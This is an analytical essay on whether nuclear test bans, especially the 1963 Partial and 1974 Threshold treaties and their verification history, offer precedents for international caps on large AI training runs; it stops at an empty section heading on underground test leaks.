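# Nuclear test bans as precedents for limiting only large AI training runs

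## What a test ban and a training cap each try to limit

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it that August, and more than 100 other countries have signed since. In 1974 the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons and leaves smaller ones legal.

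Some researchers now propose similar international agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), which would forbid the largest training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, and leave small ones free. Test bans are an obvious precedent to consider because verification is especially well developed in nuclear arms control, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. However, a test ban and a training cap limit rather different things.

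### Why states test, and what a test gives off

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission), or by combining fission with the fusing of light nuclei (fusion). Its yield is the amount of energy released, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission stage sets off a fusion stage, can have far higher yields. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives 15,000 kilotons for Castle Bravo, which the United States exploded in 1954, and about 50,000 for the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and a hundredth of Castle Bravo's.

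Designers test nuclear devices because calculations have not always predicted what a device will do. Castle Bravo released more than twice the energy its designers expected. States also test to check that existing weapons still work, to keep their laboratories skilled, and to make weapons safe. *CTBT Technical Issues Handbook* (Carrigan, Harben and colleagues), a guide for non-specialists from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describes one safety criterion. A weapon must not produce a significant nuclear yield if something like a stray bullet sets off its chemical explosive at a single point. Experimenters check this by deliberately igniting the explosive at one point. Other tests study the effects of a nuclear explosion, such as what its radiation does to electronic equipment. A device explodes at one end of a long pipe in a tunnel, its radiation strikes the equipment at the other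 end, and a fast closure blocks the pipe before the blast arrives.

Some of this work needs no nuclear yield. In hydrodynamic experiments, chemical explosives crush an inert material while sensors record the shape of the implosion. A test ban therefore restricts one source of knowledge about weapons but leaves others open, and it does not limit how many weapons a state may build or where it may put them.

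The signals an outsider can detect from a nuclear test depend on where the device explodes. In the air, the fireball's surface cools and then abruptly brightens again, and satellites can recognise this double flash. The explosion also sends out an electromagnetic pulse and very low-frequency sound that travels thousands of kilometres, and the wind carries radioactive debris to places where aircraft can sample it. Lightning can produce a similar pulse, but only a nuclear explosion leaves the same mix of debris. In deep space, there is no air to absorb the X-rays and gamma rays before they reach a satellite's detectors. Deep under water, the hot gas forms a bubble that expands and collapses up to three times. It sends out a pressure pulse each time, and a layer of the ocean that traps sound can carry these pulses across great distances to underwater microphones.

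Rock blocks most of these clues. If the tester buries the device deeply enough, the main signal that leaves the site is seismic waves. Radioactive gas may seep to the surface within minutes or only after several months, but someone generally has to be near the site to collect it. Earthquakes, quarry blasts and collapsing mines also produce seismic waves, which makes underground tests harder than other tests to identify from abroad.

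### Detection, identification and yield

A monitoring system for underground tests may have to recognise that an event has occurred and locate it (detection), establish that it was a nuclear explosion (identification), and work out how large the explosion was (yield estimation).

By the 1980s detection was the easiest of these. Modern instruments are sensitive enough; the obstacle is background noise from wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic. In July 1985 an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, 3,800 kilometres away. The signal was about 30 times stronger than the noise.

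Identifying a seismic event as an explosion or an earthquake takes more work than detecting it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that location and depth alone could rule out over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as tests, because they occurred too deep or in places where nobody would plausibly test. For the rest, analysts compare the types of waves produced. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of crust slide past each other, produces a larger share of shear waves. This difference is harder to see in smaller events, and Carrigan and colleagues show explosions and earthquakes overlapping below about magnitude 4 on a standard comparison. A state could also try to hide a test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal.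 Full decoupling can shrink the signal by a factor of up to about 70, but for a one-kiloton explosion it requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius.

To estimate an explosion's yield, analysts first compute its seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of its size, from the ground motion that stations record. They then convert magnitude into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The result is wrong if the rock under the test site differs from the rock where those explosions took place, because hot rock absorbs energy that cold, solid rock would pass on. Analysts therefore apply a bias correction, an adjustment for how well the rock under each site carries seismic waves.

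Only a threshold treaty requires governments to estimate a test's yield. A nuclear explosion violates the Partial Test Ban Treaty if it takes place in a forbidden environment, and it would violate a ban on all tests wherever it took place. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a government could detect and identify every test the other side carried out and still not know whether a particular one exceeded the legal yield.

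Better instruments alone do not settle such doubts, because monitoring is only part of verification. Monitoring collects evidence of what a party does. Much of it relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors, used without entering the other state's territory. Verification is the partly political judgement of whether the party complies. The Office of Technology Assessment compares the problem to two countries that have each promised to stay on their own side of a river. When the river freezes, thin ice deters a crossing, but how thin it must be depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far bank. In a treaty, these correspond to the consequences of getting caught and the benefit of cheating. Technicians can measure the ice, but governments must decide whether it is thin enough, and people who agree on every measurement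 may still disagree about that.

### Training runs and training compute

A current AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A training run starts from initial values and adjusts the weights automatically and repeatedly as the system processes data. The main stage, pre-training, builds general knowledge from a large and varied dataset, and for the largest models it uses thousands of specialised chips.

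Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is easy to confuse this total with the speed of the chips, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the speed of a chip to the speed of the car. The arithmetic is the same as for the car, with one more factor for the number of chips:

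training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Speed here means the rate a chip actually sustains, which is lower than its advertised maximum. Sixteen H100s, AI chips that cost roughly $30,000 each in 2025, perform about 10²² operations in a week, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That total follows if each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 600,000 seconds. A hundred times as many chips would reach it in under two hours, so a limit on training compute does not by itself limit how many chips a developer owns or how long they run.

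Training continues after pre-training. This post-training includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for good answers or successful actions. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent of the original training, though that figure is old for this field. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

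Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a trillion times the 3 × 10¹¹ needed for a single inference. But a popular model serves so many requests that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

Two other practices affect what a training limit can achieve. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so a run with little compute can benefit from an earlier run with much more. The other is publishing a trained model's weights, known as open weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run or retrain the model. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given amount of training compute, also rises as methods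 improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

A compute cap forbids training runs above a stated amount of training compute. Many laws and proposals instead allow runs above a threshold but attach duties to them, such as reporting or evaluation. The AI Act does this, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Treaty drafts often combine the two approaches. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above one threshold, require approval and monitoring for runs between that threshold and a lower one, and leave runs below the lower one unrestricted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, found that proposals commonly regulate AI above a training compute threshold but disagree on the number. The strict limits tabulated in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *Analysis of limiting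 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist to base common limits instead on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Compute is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Pre-training requires it, a developer can estimate it in advance, and others can check it afterwards. Because the largest runs cost millions of dollars and need specialised hardware, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Pistillo and colleagues regard training compute as a rough filter for models that deserve a closer look, and warn that it does not precisely measure how harmful a model may be.

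### Limiting what outsiders can check

Both kinds of agreement forbid the part of a dangerous activity that outsiders can check without placing an unacceptable burden on the parties, and permit the rest, even if it is also dangerous. Weapon designers still learned a good deal from permitted underground tests, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that substantial danger will probably come from post-training and inference on existing models. It still concentrates on large training runs, partly because the dangers are too poorly understood to support a more exact rule, and calls the result "an imprecise approach". The value of such an agreement depends on how much of the danger lies in the permitted activity and how easily the parties can move their work there.

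A compute cap resembles the 1974 treaty more than the 1963 one in form, because it sets a threshold on a continuous quantity. An inspector who has confirmed that a data centre is training a model must still measure the run's size. Unlike a nuclear test, which destroys the device and leaves its designers with data for building weapons, a training run produces the model itself, which can be copied, run and trained further. A cap that takes effect after a large run has finished therefore does nothing about the resulting model.

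Several authors have drawn on nuclear arms control for AI. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how states verified nuclear agreements, including test bans. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones states had managed before. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty in the notes to their draft agreement. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, discusses the failed negotiations for a complete test ban in 1963, then sets out a scheme for declaring and monitoring large training runs. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", because an AI race that might end in lasting monopoly may give the leader no reason for restraint.

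To judge whether the precedent is encouraging, we first need to know what the two treaties stopped and what the nuclear powers kept doing within the limits. We can then ask whether the same idea would work for training runs, where a cap would restrict the number of operations and still allow models that already exist.

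## Why the 1963 treaty left underground tests alone

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was a fallback. For most of the eight years before it, the nuclear powers had negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests, but they never agreed on how to check for underground ones.

The disagreement was already plain in October 1956, when the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that no country could set off a nuclear explosion without others recording it. On that view, a ban needed no international controls. Eisenhower answered that outsiders could count on detecting only the largest weapons. Both statements appear in the U.S. Department of State's official history of the talks, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. In June 1957 Moscow offered to accept international control posts, but the two sides kept arguing until 1963 about how much they could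 learn from abroad.

### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA described the meeting as effectively a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts compared air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. They proposed 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships, supplemented by aircraft flights. They accepted that some seismic events would remain ambiguous until someone inspected the site.

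The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower announced that American tests would stop on 31 October and invited Moscow to negotiate, as Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?* recounts. Soviet tests ended on 3 November. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then did not test for almost three years, although France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first device in February 1960. The moratorium rested on conditional public statements and gave no one the right to inspect.

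Results from the last American tests before the moratorium made the talks harder. A *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, in the State Department's historical series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, records that James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, briefed senior officials on data from Hardtack II, a test series of October 1958. American underground tests had shown that the methods the experts had recommended for telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than they had believed, according to the U.S. Department of State history. Soviet scientists did not accept the American interpretation. Joint technical talks in late 1959 ended with very little agreement, according to a White House *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* of 3 February 1960. By then Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary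 Moratorium*, had declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice first.

### The magnitude 4.75 proposal

In January 1960 American officials met in secret to consider a partial test ban. George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian, proposed forbidding underground tests above a fixed seismic magnitude. He handed out a table of what the Geneva control system was expected to record in the Soviet Union each year. The table is included with the minutes, another *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

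| Seismic magnitude | Equivalent yield (kilotons) | Soviet earthquakes above this magnitude | Unidentified events | Unidentified events without stations in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 110 | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| 5.00 | 43 | 59 | 8 | 27 |
| 4.75 | 19 | 105 | 25 | 70 |
| 4.50 | 8 | 185 | 95 | 150 |
| 4.25 | 3.3 | 335 | 245 | 300 |
| 4.00 | 1.45 | 580 | 490 | 545 |

The yields assume rock like that around Rainier, an earlier American underground test. Each increase of 0.25 in magnitude multiplies the yield by about 2.4, so an error of 0.2 doubles or halves the estimated yield. Kistiakowsky expected errors of 0.1 to 0.2, so he thought a state that wanted to stay legal could safely test only up to about half the nominal yield.

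His group recommended a threshold of 4.75 and acknowledged that the choice was not purely technical. One advantage was that it matched Blanca, a Hardtack test for which the Americans had instrument readings. A higher threshold would have weakened the case for control posts on Soviet soil, since fewer events would have needed checking. A lower one would have required many more inspections and made it more tempting to muffle a test in a cavity. The two governments also disagreed about how large a test 4.75 allowed. The Americans thought it allowed ten kilotons and possibly more, while the Soviets concluded from the same Hardtack data that it allowed only about two.

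Douglas Dillon, the acting Secretary of State, noticed that the limit applied to the seismic signal and not to the explosion, so if the weapons laboratories needed a 30-kiloton test, they could muffle it and stay within the treaty.

The number of inspections was based on similar reasoning. Draft instructions for the American delegation, in *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960), proposed inspecting 20 percent of unidentified events above the threshold, or 10 percent of all events the system located. The drafters expected this to mean 10 to 20 inspections a year. In the table, 10 percent of the 105 earthquakes is about 10, and 20 percent of the 70 unidentified events is 14. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, remarked that after all these calculations they were back at ten, a number the British foreign secretary had already suggested. Dillon pointed out that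 the British had meant ten inspections for a ban on all tests.

In *The President's News Conference* of 11 February 1960, Eisenhower announced the offer to end all tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, tests in space as far out as the parties could agree on effective controls, and underground tests "which can be monitored". Joint research would allow the parties to extend the ban later. When a reporter asked whether the underground limit would be 20 kilotons or 30, Eisenhower left the figure to negotiation. A second White House briefing paper, the Eisenhower Library's *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (17 February 1960), puts the limit at magnitude 4.75, or 19 kilotons, which agrees with Kistiakowsky's table.

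The Soviet government formally rejected the offer on 16 February, but on 19 March it proposed to accept a treaty with the 4.75 threshold if all parties also promised not to test below it while joint research went on. American officials understood that the promise would last four or five years. The *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records their discussion of the proposal on 22 March. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, urged rejection because nobody could check the promise. Others worried about how rejection would look, since Britain regarded the Soviet move as a breakthrough and even the American public thought that Moscow had made a large concession.

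The *Draft Paper with Eisenhower's Revisions* (1960), dated 23 March, set out Eisenhower's compromise, which combined the threshold treaty with a voluntary pause in tests below the threshold. He could promise the pause only until his term ended in January 1961. When the Western delegates presented the joint declaration that followed, the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, called it "a very encouraging step forward", according to *Bomb Ban Proposal "Very Encouraging"*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. For a few weeks both sides accepted a threshold of seismic magnitude 4.75 in principle and disagreed only about how long to refrain from tests below it, how to run the research and how many inspections to allow.

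It went no further, and by June Moscow had disowned its scientists' statements about joint seismic research. Secretary of State Christian Herter later expressed regret about this, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In March 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, asked Tsarapkin whether Moscow would sign the existing Western draft if the threshold fell to zero, which would have turned it into a full ban. Tsarapkin refused, according to the *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. This suggests that the Soviets objected mainly to the Western control system, not to the exemption for small tests.

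### Three inspections or seven

In public, the dispute became about how many inspections to allow. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy and offered two or three a year. The offer revived Moscow's earlier acceptance of inspections in principle, which it had withdrawn in November 1961.

In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) explained how the United States had arrived at its original, higher figure. Soviet scientists claimed their country had at most 60 unidentified seismic events a year, and American scientists thought there might be 100. Washington wanted one inspection for every five events, which gave 12 inspections on the Soviet count and 20 on the American. After instruments improved, Dean was able to speak of eight to ten. Early in 1963 the United States came down to seven, as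 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time.

Soviet officials presented their offer of two or three inspections as a political concession and did not claim to have calculated the number. Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister, told Dean that Soviet national instruments could identify every nuclear explosion, and he rejected any scientific link between unidentified events and inspections. Khrushchev wrote in January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary and that he had conceded two or three only to reach agreement. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, Tsarapkin called the offer a gesture of goodwill to help Washington with its "internal difficulties" and said that it met the American wish for a deterrent. He added that Moscow had not named the figure as a basis for bargaining. The *Memorandum of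 Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that his American counterpart, William Foster, had complained a week earlier that the Soviet Union had never gone above three since 1959, while the United States had halved its own demand.

A misunderstanding made matters worse. Khrushchev believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that the United States might accept two to four inspections, which Dean denied. According to the American record of their talk on 30 October 1962, in *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, Dean mentioned "a small number". He wrote that about a week later he had explained that this meant eight to ten.

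Either quota would have left most suspicious events uninspected. If there were 60 unidentified events and inspectors chose among them at random, any given event would have had a 5 percent chance of being inspected under a quota of three, and about a 12 percent chance under a quota of seven. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, though, and a state planning a series of tests would have run the risk each time. Dean thought three inspections would in practice amount to one, because the Americans would never dare use their last and would quarrel over whether to use the others.

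Moscow said it feared that inspectors would spy. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), his reply to the December offer, Kennedy agreed to any reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled, provided they could confirm their location and move freely within the small area under inspection. He refused Khrushchev's request to limit inspections to earthquake zones, because an unexplained event would be most suspicious where earthquakes are rare. He conceded that such an event might occur near a sensitive military installation, but offered only the hope that the two sides could arrange something. Khrushchev had also offered three unmanned seismic stations, but Kennedy replied that they were outside the most active earthquake regions, where they would have been most useful.

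Daley argues in War on the Rocks that no technical expert produced either the Soviet figure of three inspections a year or the American figure of seven, and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. That is clearly right about three. The American figures began with a count of unidentified events, but the decision to inspect one in five was a judgement about deterrence, and the last reduction, to seven, is hard to derive from that formula. It would imply only 35 unidentified events a year, far fewer than even Soviet scientists had claimed. Agreeing on a number would not have settled everything, because the two sides still differed over how large an area to inspect, who would serve on the teams and which events would qualify.

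### What the treaty forbids

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the three powers would meet in Moscow. In a speech on 2 July, Khrushchev called for a ban that left out underground tests. The talks opened on 15 July and the negotiators initialled a treaty ten days later. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

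Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963; Nuclear Threat Initiative copy) obliges each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The ban includes peaceful explosions. Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained to Kennedy that outsiders could not tell these from weapon tests without additional controls.

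The same article also forbids an explosion in "any other environment", including underground, if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the territory of the state that carried it out. An underground test is therefore legal, whatever its yield, as long as its debris stays within the country. The clause does not rule out a later ban on all tests, which the parties say in the preamble they are seeking. A second paragraph forbids each party to cause, encourage or take part in a prohibited explosion anywhere else.

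The remaining articles deal with amendment, membership, duration and languages. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the subject of the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty provides for no inspectors, control posts or organisation to judge complaints. The parties relied on national technical means, and other countries seemed content with that, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). These methods had worked well above ground. In 1949, American aircraft routinely sampling the air over the Pacific discovered the first Soviet test, which nobody in Washington was expecting.

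The debris clause suits this arrangement well. A breach leaves evidence outside the offending state, where others can collect it without permission.

### How far detectability explains the line

The usual explanation is that the treaty banned only the tests each side could detect from abroad. The U.S. Department of State history supports this explanation, since Khrushchev's July proposal covered the environments that both governments believed their existing systems could police. Later evidence also shows that the West was right to be cautious about small underground tests. The National Academy of Sciences reports that when seismologists gained access to Central Asian records after the Soviet Union broke up, they found 26 explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site that distant stations had missed, most of them below one kiloton.

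Difficulty of detection does not explain why the treaty also allowed very large underground tests. Eisenhower had said in 1956 that others would probably notice such tests. In Kistiakowsky's table, a threshold of 110 kilotons leaves only three to eight unidentified events a year, though his figures assumed control posts inside the Soviet Union, which the 1963 treaty did not provide. A threshold would have banned the largest tests, but the parties would have had to agree on how to convert seismic magnitude into yield, and in 1960 their yield estimates for the same magnitude had differed by a factor of five or more. It is much simpler to determine whether a device exploded in the air or underground. A compute cap cannot rely on a similar distinction, because large and small training runs can use the same chips in the same buildings.

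The 1963 treaty also bans tests throughout outer space, including regions the parties might not have been able to monitor. In January 1960 Kistiakowsky acknowledged gaps in the ability to detect tests far from Earth, and Eisenhower's offer the next month covered only regions of space that the parties could monitor. Tests far from Earth were expensive and nobody could conduct many of them soon, so the parties gave up little by forgoing them.

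Fallout is another explanation, but it is hard to separate from detectability because the rock that hides an explosion also traps its debris. Public alarm grew after the Castle Bravo test of 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the people of a nearby atoll. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan. Scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, building up in children's bones, and American public support for a test ban rose from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who call the treaty a direct response to concern about environmental damage.

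The diplomatic record supports much of this. Eisenhower presented his 1960 offer as a way to stop radioactivity rising and "allay worldwide concern", and the treaty's preamble includes the aim of ending "the contamination of man's environment". The debris clause makes sense as a rule against fallout whether or not it helps with detection. Fallout gave governments a strong reason to stop atmospheric tests, but it does not explain why they spent years arguing over underground ones, which a treaty meant only to prevent contamination could have left out from the start.

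The Cuban missile crisis is a more plausible cause of the treaty's timing than fallout or detection, neither of which explains why agreement came in 1963. The United States and Britain had offered a ban that exempted underground tests in 1962, and Moscow had refused it. Instruments did not improve enough in the following year to account for the change. The crisis left Kennedy and Khrushchev more anxious to reach some agreement, and the quarrel over inspections had already shown that a full ban was unattainable.

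Some American officials also wanted to keep testing. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes a deep ambivalence in American policy, which sought to control nuclear weapons while continuing to develop them. This ambivalence showed in the meetings of 1960, when McCone asked whether "elbow room" for military requirements was a legitimate reason to adjust the threshold, and Dillon said it was, within limits. The Atomic Energy Commission preferred magnitude 5, equivalent to 43 kilotons, but would accept 4.75. In March, McCone warned that a long halt which the Soviets might secretly ignore would turn the United States into a "second class nuclear power".

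These interests only partly explain why the treaty allowed underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to test in the atmosphere and under water, partly to learn how to destroy a submarine without endangering the crew of the attacking ship, but the treaty banned tests in both environments. The United States was also prepared in 1962 and 1963 to sign a full ban if the Soviet Union accepted enough inspections. The laboratories' wishes probably mattered more after the inspection talks failed, because they had much less reason to oppose a treaty that let them keep testing underground.

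Some officials doubted that such freedom would be much use. In January 1960 Gates asked whether it would be politically possible to run an extensive programme below a legal threshold, "for example, 10 tests a year". Dillon expected people to object to underground tests whether or not a treaty permitted them. Philip Farley, a State Department official, added that the proposed treaty would at least have dealt with the pollution.

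## What happened to testing after 1963

After the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted all their acknowledged nuclear tests underground. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more often than they had in the 1950s. The table compares 1951–58, the last years before the moratorium, with 1964–74, which runs from the treaty's first full year to the signing of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

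| Country | 1951–58, in the atmosphere or under water | 1951–58, underground | 1964–74, in the atmosphere or under water | 1964–74, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 166 | 22 | 0 | 411 |
| Soviet Union | 82 | 0 | 0 | about 195 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The later American and British figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), whose count of 188 American tests for 1951–58 matches the table. The Soviet figure comes from the official list Russia published in the 1990s. Both lists include explosions for peaceful purposes. Britain tested in Nevada, jointly with the United States, and did not test from 1966 to 1973.

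Together the three countries went from about 36 tests a year before the treaty to about 55 after it. The increase is smaller if we also count the moratorium and the burst of tests in 1961 and 1962, which bring the average before the treaty to about 45 a year.

The tests became much smaller, however. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, estimates that atmospheric tests by all countries released a total of 440 megatons (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons). Underground tests released only 90 megatons, although there were more than three times as many. The average atmospheric test therefore released about 800 kilotons, and the average underground test about 50. Twenty-five enormous explosions account for about two-thirds of the atmospheric total, which raises the atmospheric average.

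The largest American underground test, on Amchitka Island in Alaska on 6 November 1971, had a yield of just under 5 megatons. The largest Soviet one was on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya on 27 October 1973, and the official list gives its yield only as a range, 1.5 to 10 megatons. Nobody tried a test close to the size of the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba underground, where it would have been extremely hard to contain. The 1963 treaty therefore ruled out the very largest tests in practice, although it set no limit on yield.

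### The price of the Senate's consent

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four "safeguards", and Kennedy promised Senate leaders in writing to carry them out. Under these safeguards, the government would run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests. It would maintain its weapons laboratories and keep good scientists in them. It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and it would improve its ability to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

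The government largely kept these promises. The United States carried out 45 tests in 1964 and 56 in 1968, more than in any earlier year except 1958 and 1962. It kept Johnston Island in the Pacific available as a base for atmospheric tests. Over the next decade it also built better seismic stations and put various sensors on satellites, according to the National Academy of Sciences.

The safeguards won the treaty military support by committing the United States to an active test programme. They may even have increased the number of tests, though it is hard to say how many the laboratories would have run without them. The laboratories had their own reasons to test underground once they could no longer test in the air.

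### Weapon development underground

For a typical American underground test, engineers drilled a vertical shaft, lowered the device and its instruments into it, and filled it to hold in the debris. Cables carried the measurements to the surface in the instant before the explosion destroyed the instruments. Afterwards a crew could drill back down to collect samples of gas and melted rock, whose radioactive contents helped show how well the device had worked. The roof of the cavity left by the explosion often fell in, and in more than half of all cases the collapse reached the surface and left a crater. Of the 815 underground tests that the U.S. Department of Energy attributes to the United States alone, 739 took place in shafts and 67 in tunnels. The other nine were shallow explosions meant to dig craters.

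Designers could still develop new weapons with underground tests. Minuteman III and Poseidon, the first American missiles to carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, entered service in 1970 and 1971 with warheads that the laboratories had developed after the treaty. These warheads had to be light, and their yields were far below a megaton, so they were well suited to underground testing. The laboratories also developed warheads for two missiles meant to destroy incoming warheads. The short-range Sprint carried a low-yield warhead with enhanced radiation. Spartan, designed to destroy its targets above the atmosphere with X-rays, carried a much larger warhead, which was proved in the Amchitka test of 1971. The Soviet Union also fielded missiles with multiple warheads in the 1970s.

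The treaty did make some things impossible to learn by testing. The United States had last exploded weapons at high altitude in 1962, in a series called Operation Fishbowl, and could not repeat those tests after 1963. Its designers could test Spartan's warhead in an underground shaft, but they could not explode it in space to learn how it would affect radar, radio and its target. The armed forces also could not fire a missile with a live warhead and let it explode at the end of its flight, as the US Navy had done once, in 1962. Engineers had to rely on older data, calculation and tests of separate parts.

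These were real restrictions, but they did not stop either superpower from replacing its main weapons. The treaty affected how designers worked and what they could measure much more than whether they could produce a new warhead.

### How far fallout fell

The treaty's effect on fallout is easier to see. Strontium-90 is a useful measure because an American and a British network both sampled rain around the world and obtained similar results. The table shows their measurements for the northern hemisphere, as UNSCEAR reports them, alongside the total yield of each year's atmospheric tests. A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.

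| Year | Yield of atmospheric tests worldwide (megatons) | Strontium-90 deposited in the northern hemisphere (petabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 56.8 | 23.3 |
| 1959 | 0 | 38.9 |
| 1960 | 0.07 | 9.7 |
| 1961 | 86.5 | 13.0 |
| 1962 | 170.4 | 53.4 |
| 1963 | 0 | 97.0 |
| 1964 | 0.02 | 61.3 |
| 1965 | 0.04 | 28.6 |
| 1966 | 1.1 | 12.1 |
| 1967 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

Fallout deposition dropped by 94 percent between 1963 and 1967. In the southern hemisphere, which received much less fallout, deposition peaked a year later, in 1964. UNSCEAR estimates that the average person's yearly dose from all atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and had fallen below 0.006 millisieverts by the 1990s. People living downwind of the test sites received far more.

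The treaty does not explain all of this decline. The last Soviet atmospheric test took place on 25 December 1962, more than seven months before the foreign ministers signed the treaty, and the American series had ended in November. Large explosions throw debris into the stratosphere, where it stays for months or years before it sinks and rain washes it out. Strontium-90 stayed there for a little over a year on average, so the 1963 peak came from tests in 1961 and 1962. Fallout would have dropped steeply after any pause in testing, as it did during the moratorium, when deposition fell by 75 percent between 1959 and 1960 without any treaty.

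*Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* calculates Americans' radiation doses up to 1972 because long-lived radioactive debris was still falling from the stratosphere well after the tests that produced it.

The treaty can explain why fallout did not rise again as it had after the moratorium, which collapsed after three years. By 1963, deposition was two and a half times its 1959 level. The 1962 tests alone put about 72 megatons' worth of fission products into the global atmosphere. At UNSCEAR's rate of 3.9 petabecquerels of strontium-90 per megaton of fission, that is about 280 petabecquerels, almost half of what has fallen worldwide from all atmospheric tests. Another series of that size would have reversed the decline within a year or two.

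### Leaks from underground tests

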